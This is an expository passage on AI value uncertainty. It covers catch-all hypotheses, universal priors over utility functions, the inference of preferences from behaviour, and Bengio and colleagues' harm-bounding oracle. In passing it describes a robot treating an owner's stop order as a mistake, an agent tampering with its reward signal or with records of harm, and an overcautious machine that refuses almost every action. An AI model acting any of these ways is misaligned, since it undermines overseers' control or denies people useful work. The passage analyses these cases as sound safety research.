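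Nothing the robot has observed favours 30 over 10. Clearing the boxes could be a large loss if they hold letters from the owner's late mother, but it could be worth far more than the robot thinks if they are growing the mould that makes the owner cough. If the designer considers large losses and large gains equally likely, L is zero and the robot acts as if it had no catch-all. The robot also can't tell from the owner's choices whether a loss under one hypothesis is 10 or 30 times a gain under another, because behaviour doesn't determine the scale of the rewards.

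The prior matters just as much. At a probability of 0.01, the loss would have to exceed 99 to stop the robot, while at 0.2 it would only have to exceed 4. A designer can therefore make the robot as cautious or incautious as they like by changing the prior and the loss, and no data contradict either number. The designer also has to decide that clearing the boxes is riskier than leaving them if the catch-all is true. The robot's caution comes from this judgement about which actions are safe.

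### A catch-all that predicts nothing in particular

The catch-all's probability also changes as data arrive, and how it changes depends on the likelihood its designer chose. A natural choice is a flat likelihood, which gives every possible observation the same probability.

In the taxi example, suppose now that one day in ten is icy and the woman still takes the slow road only on ice. The taxi assigns probability 0.95 to the false hypothesis that she takes the fast road 90% of the time whatever the weather, and 0.05 to a catch-all that gives each road probability one half. Over ten days with one icy one, her choices have probability 0.9⁹ × 0.1 = 0.039 under the named hypothesis and 1/1024 under the catch-all. The odds against the catch-all therefore rise from 19 to 1 to about 750 to 1. After 100 days, ten of them icy, they are about 2 × 10¹⁷ to 1.

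The catch-all is true in this example, because she cares about skidding and no named hypothesis includes this. It still loses probability to the wrong hypothesis, which predicts her choices well. The loss needed to make the taxi cautious rises with the odds in favor of the wrong hypothesis, from 19 to 750 and then to 2 × 10¹⁷. A flat catch-all amounts to the specific hypothesis that she chooses by tossing a coin, so it gains probability only relative to hypotheses that predict her choices worse than a coin toss would. It resembles the low β that can signal a missing feature in this respect.

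A designer might instead score the catch-all by how well its best hypothesis fits the record. Some probability function always fits the record perfectly, so this catch-all would have a probability of 0.58 after ten days and close to 1 after 100. The same would happen even if the named hypothesis were true.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's rule for newcomers suggests a middle course, in which the catch-all always predicts exactly what the taxi predicts. Its probability then stays at 0.05, so the taxi's successful predictions can't lower it, but the woman's objections can't raise it either.

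### The case for including it anyway

Leaving out the catch-all also amounts to giving it a prior of zero, which is the hardest value to defend. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised giving a probability of zero only to logical falsehoods, and "the owner cares about something that isn't on the list" is clearly not one. De Canson's examples suggest that a better number could come from past cases. A manufacturer might know that engineers had to add a missing consideration in eight of the last hundred homes. A prior of 0.08 would then be reasonable, if the next home is like the others and the engineers noticed most of what was missing.

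The size of the loss, L, also matters less if the robot can ask the owner. Suppose she can reliably say whether she minds losing the boxes, and the question annoys her enough to subtract 0.1 from the value of the outcome. Asking is then worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, since the robot clears the attic only if she agrees. Acting without asking is worth 0.95 − 0.05L, so the robot should ask whenever L is above 2. Designers who disagree about whether the loss is 10 or 30 can still agree that the robot should ask. The robot also doesn't need to know what is in the boxes for the owner to say no. Without the catch-all, clearing the boxes is the best action under every hypothesis, so her answer wouldn't change what the robot does and it wouldn't ask.

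A catch-all can also give an order to stop more weight. Suppose owners give such an order in 1% of jobs if a named hypothesis is true, and in 20% if none is. One order then raises the catch-all's probability from 0.05 to 0.51, and any loss above 0.95 is enough to make the robot stop. A robot without a catch-all would have to treat the order as a mistake, as Carey's faulty system did.

But if an order to stop raises the catch-all's probability, the absence of one must lower it. After 20 jobs without an order, the odds against the catch-all have grown from 19 to 1 to about 1,350 to 1. An order on the next job reduces them only to 67 to 1, so the robot carries on unless the assumed loss is above 67. The owner may have given no order because the 20 jobs went well, or because the owner had not yet looked for the letters. A designer could fix the catch-all's probability at 0.05, but the robot would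 then no longer follow Bayes' rule, and it would keep asking about boxes its owner had already told it to throw away.

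## Whether a very broad prior over objectives solves the problem

An agent could consider every hypothesis that a computer program can express, instead of relying on a catch-all hypothesis with no content. Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior of this kind, now called a universal prior, for prediction in 1964. Applied to values, it would give some probability to every utility function that a program can compute, including those that no designer has thought of.

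### A weight for every program

The definition starts from a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another. Let K(U) be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes the utility function U. This length is called the Kolmogorov complexity of U. The prior weight is

w(U) = 2^(−K(U))

Each extra bit of program length halves a program's prior weight, and the weights add up to at most one. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates this with two short Python programs. One prints zeros forever, and the other prints ten zeros and then ones forever. The second is longer, so after ten zeros the prior favours another zero.

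Some defenders of value uncertainty suggest a universal prior in reply to Yudkowsky's example, in which the agent's list of possible utility functions omitted people's real one, V. A universal prior includes V if V is computable. Likewise, the taxi's prior would include a hypothesis about ice even if its designers had never thought of ice.

With a correct observation model, the −ln w bound applies, and each bit of program length adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to it. If the true utility function takes 1,000 bits, the agent's total excess log-loss cannot exceed 693 nats. Suppose the taxi's hypothesis about ice allows for a mistake one day in twenty and is 100 bits longer than the hypothesis that the woman takes the fast road 60% of the time. If half the days are icy and she makes no mistakes, the ice hypothesis gains 0.66 nats a day on its rival and overtakes it after 105 days. If the ice hypothesis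 is 1,000 bits longer, overtaking takes almost three years.

A very broad prior can give the true objective function a weight as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. That is far too small to keep the agent away from an outcome that is terrible under the true function. The prior protects people only after evidence has raised this weight, so the evidence has to favour the true function over its rivals.

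### A utility function does not predict behaviour

The programs in Solomonoff induction output observations, so an agent can compare each program's output with what it has seen. A program that computes a utility function outputs a number for each outcome, and a person's behaviour can't contradict those numbers without a rule for how behaviour depends on preferences. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* calls this rule a bridging law, and argues that finding it is almost the entire problem and that a prior over preferences is of little use without it.

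*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes an agent that treats its reward signal as evidence about an unknown utility function, in order to remove its incentive to tamper with the signal. But the agent still needs to know how likely each reward is under each utility function. If an owner presses the reward button whenever the floor looks clean, an agent that assumes the button tracks real cleanliness will learn the wrong utility function, however many it considers.

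Designers must also choose what a utility function takes as input. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) develops a general class of utility functions for agents that reason about their whole history of actions and observations. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), the input is the agent's complete sequence of perceptions. A household robot with this kind of utility function could care about waking a baby only if doing so eventually affected what its sensors detected.

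The 2009 paper also proves, under some further assumptions, that if an agent's prior covers all computable hypotheses and its utility function has no upper or lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. This happens because a short program can describe an outcome with an enormous utility. If some n-bit hypotheses lead to utilities of 4ⁿ and others to −4ⁿ, weighting them by 2⁻ⁿ leaves terms of 2ⁿ and −2ⁿ, whose sum does not converge. Designers can avoid this by mapping every utility function into a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, but they then have to choose the mapping, and people's behaviour does not determine the scale.

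### Simplicity does not separate values from mistakes

One can instead put the universal prior on pairs of a reward function and a planner. The planner is a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, and it includes all of a person's biases and mistakes. Each pair predicts behaviour, so Bayes' rule applies. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a preference for simple pairs does not lead to the right one.

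"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" assumes that the machine already knows the person's policy π, which gives her action in every situation, so more data cannot help. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π, so knowing π does not rule out any reward function. An earlier theorem implies that, whatever the machine then does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible.

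A preference for simplicity usually overcomes results of this kind. The table applies Armstrong and Mindermann's argument to the woman in the taxi, who takes the fast road on dry days and the slow road on icy ones. All five pairs are compatible with her behaviour.

| Planner | Reward function | Best road on an icy day |
|---|---|---|
| Produces her behaviour whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Either |
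| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 otherwise | Slow |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 otherwise | Fast |
| Pursues the reward, with human biases | Arriving safely and on time | Slow |
| Pursues the opposite of the reward, with the same biases | The negative of arriving safely and on time | Fast |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. The proof that these pairs are simple has two steps. First, applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Second, a short program can build each degenerate pair from the policy. In a language where these operations add at most c bits, all three pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair.

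Adding two minus signs turns the fourth pair into the fifth, so their complexities also differ by at most c. If c is 10, the prior odds between the woman's values and their exact opposite lie between 1,024 to 1 and 1 to 1,024. The theorem does not determine which the prior favours, and her behaviour cannot change the odds.

The claim that the degenerate pairs beat the right one is less secure, because it requires the right pair to be much longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture. They argue that an accurate planner must contain a lot of detail. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and may change their minds when the order of the questions changes. If the right pair were 100 bits longer than a degenerate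 one, the prior odds against it would be about 10³⁰ to 1, and the machine would still predict her behaviour perfectly.

Critics reply that the right pair may be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, if people really have goals and ways of pursuing them. They add that the same argument would count against physics. Someone could write the whole history of the universe into its initial conditions and add a law that does nothing, yet many people trust simplicity to identify the real laws. Armstrong answers that predicting events is like learning the policy, and that dividing the policy into values and mistakes is a separate step. Nobody has found a simple calculation that extracts people's biases from their behaviour. The critics make a good point about generating behaviour, but the proof that the reversed pair has similar complexity doesn't rely on the conjecture.

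Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that machines need "normative assumptions" about what people value or how rational they are, and cannot learn these assumptions from observation alone. People must share such assumptions, since they often agree about who is behaving irrationally.

### Which programming language?

The length of a program depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language that encodes the right pair as a single 0 and makes every other pair extremely long. The theorem would fail in that language, but its designer would already have to know the right pair. A pair's complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant. This constant is roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages, and it can be arbitrarily large.

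Neth notes that in some languages, a sequence of ten zeros followed by ones is simpler than a sequence of endless zeros. The usual reply is that different universal priors make the same predictions given enough data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that the choice of prior matters only for short sequences, so giving the agent existing scientific knowledge first largely removes the problem.

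This is a good reply for prediction, but it doesn't cover values that lead to the same behaviour. In the kitchen with the two cups, one language might make "likes tea" ten bits shorter than "takes what is nearest", and another might do the reverse. A robot using the first language would start with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of "likes tea", and a robot using the second would start with odds of 1,024 to 1 against it. As long as the tea stays nearer, both hypotheses predict the same choice, so neither robot's odds change.

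An agent that acts can also fail to correct its prior, even when it observes its own rewards. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has a universal prior over computable environments and maximises its expected reward, which is between 0 and 1. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a "dogmatic prior" for AIXI. They choose any computable policy, then give a weight of 1/2 to a "hell" hypothesis and ε/2 to an ordinary universal mixture. Under the hell hypothesis, which is like the one that trapped the two players of matching pennies, the agent earns nothing forever once it deviates from the policy.

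Both hypotheses predict the same observations while the agent follows the policy, so their odds stay at 1 to ε. The expected value of deviating is at most ε/(1 + ε), because only the ordinary mixture allows any reward afterwards. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as the expected value of following it is more than ε. With ε = 0.1, the expected value of deviating is at most about 0.09. If the policy correctly predicts only every third digit of a sequence, it earns 1/3 per step on average, and AIXI keeps following it even though random guessing would earn 1/2.

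The dogmatic prior still gives every computable environment a positive weight. With ε = 0.1, its programming language needs only four extra bits to run any program from the ordinary language, so the language isn't obviously perverse. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another universal prior that stops a computable version of AIXI from acting. Requiring a natural programming language might exclude such priors, but Leike and Hutter report that the best-known attempt to define one failed.

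One remedy is to add exploration, which can make an agent's average performance approach the best possible, whatever universal prior it has. But Leike and Hutter warn that the agent must then try actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The other remedy, from the online discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, is a learning phase in which operators override the agent's controls, so that it sees what happens when it deviates.

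Both remedies depend on the agent observing its reward, which a household robot cannot do. If the robot's prior is that the owner secretly hates any change of routine, and its planner hypotheses allow for owners who hide their feelings, then a smile after a forced change is only weak evidence that the owner liked it.

### Approximations leave hypotheses out

A machine cannot compute a universal prior exactly. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, traces the difficulty to the requirements that a universal method be able to learn every computable pattern and that it be computable itself. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used the same diagonal argument as in matching pennies to show that no method meets both. Sterkenburg also notes that limiting the class to computable hypotheses is already an assumption about the world, though a very weak one.

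A real machine therefore has to use an approximation. Suppose its designers include every program of up to 50 bits that finishes within a day. They would have to consider about 10¹⁵ candidates, and if the true utility function needed 60 bits, it would still have a prior probability of zero and the machine would be misspecified in the same way as the taxi.

Supporters could reply that a large approximation is better than a short list of hypotheses, which is probably true. But Neth shows that this reply conflicts with the earlier one about programming languages. Exact universal priors, which no machine can compute, come to agree as data accumulate, but computable approximations to them do not always do so. Designers who use an approximation therefore have to defend their choice of language.

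### Caution under every definition of harm

A machine with many hypotheses could refuse any action that would be harmful under at least one plausible hypothesis. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A machine that follows the most worried member never underestimates the harm. Because some theories are much less credible than others, Bengio and colleagues keep only the plausible ones.

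The machine ranks its theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose the true theory has prior probability w. If α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the set, and

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory in the set

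Suppose four theories have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. The third gives an action a 40% chance of causing harm, and the others give it 1%. The average weighted by probability is 4.5%, so a machine that blocks actions when this average is above 10% allows the action. Another machine blocks an action if any theory in a restricted set gives it more than a 10% chance of causing harm. To decide whether a theory belongs in the set, the machine divides its probability by the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones, and drops the theory if the result is below α. For the third theory the result is 0.09/0.99 = 0.091, so the machine blocks the action if α is 0.05 and allows it if α is 0.1.

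This rule can protect people even when the data cannot distinguish between two hypotheses. A robot that has kept both "spare the rug" and "don't wake the baby" would still stay off the creaking boards after someone takes the rug away. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about tampering with records. The hypotheses "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well until the recording fails. A machine that keeps both could avoid tampering even the first time, provided that tampering counts as harmful under the "harm occurred" hypothesis.

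The protection can make the agent useless. In one experiment, an agent chose among ten options that paid random amounts, and an episode ended in an explosion if a payment was too high. The agent considered 1,024 possible reward rules. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected an action and often caused an explosion. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every action and earned little.

Under a universal prior, α has to be far smaller. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits, a 95% guarantee needs α below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³. A theory that nothing unusual happens until tomorrow, when every action becomes harmful, fits the past as well as a sensible theory does. If it takes 50 more bits to write, it is about 10⁻¹⁵ times as probable as the sensible theory, so it easily stays in the set. The machine therefore does nothing tomorrow, and a similar theory stops it the day after. If, under some theory in the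 set, doing nothing is also harmful, the machine has no permitted option.

Critics conclude that a machine that avoids harm under all possible definitions is safe but useless. They doubt that it is much easier to find a set of definitions that includes the right one and still lets the machine act than to find the right definition itself. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. Their guarantees also require the true theory to have positive prior probability.

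### Values that no single number represents

All these arguments assume that people's values take the form of a utility function. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, denies this, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. Given any two outcomes, a utility function either ranks one higher or makes them exactly equal. Suppose someone prefers neither a career in nursing nor one in music. If the two were equal for her, an extra $100 a year for nursing would make her prefer it. If it doesn't, no utility function represents her preferences, and a prior over all computable utility functions assigns her actual values zero probability.

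Designers could widen the class to include incomplete rankings, since programs can represent those too. Spizzirri agrees that this would help but argues that it only postpones the problem. When the machine has to act, it must weigh the values against each other, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person, and asking about every decision takes too much human time. For a household robot, asking about the hard cases may be good enough. But the machine can no longer simply average utilities over its posterior, so it also can't use the usual calculation to decide when asking is worthwhile.

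Berlin's view is influential but contested, and a utility function might still approximate human values well enough for many tasks. Spizzirri also argues that the meaning of values changes as machines change the world. For example, a user's consent may mean less if they trust an assistant that was rewarded in training for winning their trust. A fixed prior over fixed functions does not allow for such changes in meaning.

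### Priors built from psychology and data

The alternative is to use existing knowledge about people. Christiano reports Russell's hope that cognitive science can keep pace with AI. Keeping pace requires much less than a universal prior, because the model has to be accurate only over the range of actions that a machine can take. A straight line was good enough for the garden robot while it could use no more than 2 litres of water. The risk is that machines gain new options faster than psychologists can test the model on them.

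Data can provide some of this structure. *Supervised Reward Inference* accepts that simplicity cannot identify people's true preferences and, like Shah and colleagues, uses tasks with known rewards. It trains a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without first learning how people plan. The known rewards supply the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing.

Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant shows that a structured prior can work well in an enormous hypothesis class. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so a uniform prior would give each one about the same weight as a universal prior gives to a 1,329-bit program. The assistant instead learned from a collection of house designs, using a neural network to predict which block belonged in each place given what the builder had done so far. After a player outlined the foundation, the assistant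 could dig it out. When it had made the walls too tall and the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

With the most realistic simulated builder, the assistant placed about 26% of the house correctly, and the builder's actions fell from 245 to 179. With an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, which contributed 3%, the builder took 241 actions. Human participants rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, well below the first assistant's.

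These results show that a huge number of possible goals need not be an obstacle if the goals have a structure the machine can learn. In Minecraft, a few blocks reveal a lot about the rest of a house. But the assistant might do much worse with a player who wanted to build something unlike any house it was trained on.

Designers can combine the two kinds of prior, for example by giving a structured prior a weight of 0.99 and a universal prior the remaining 0.01. The mixture adds only 0.01 nats to the bound on total log-loss if the structured prior contains the truth, and 4.6 nats if only the universal prior does, as if every program were about seven bits longer. For prediction, including the universal prior therefore guards against omissions in the structured prior while adding little to the loss bound, though a real machine could only approximate the universal part.

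The mixture protects against a missing hypothesis only if the data can eventually favour that hypothesis. A household robot using it would give some probability from the first day to the explanation that its owner avoids the creaking floorboards because a baby is sleeping. If the owner kept avoiding the boards after the rug had gone to the cleaner's, that probability could rise. Until then, the odds between the rug and the baby would depend entirely on the prior. Data from other homes with babies could make those odds reasonable, but the lengths of two computer programs are not evidence of how often parents avoid creaking floors.
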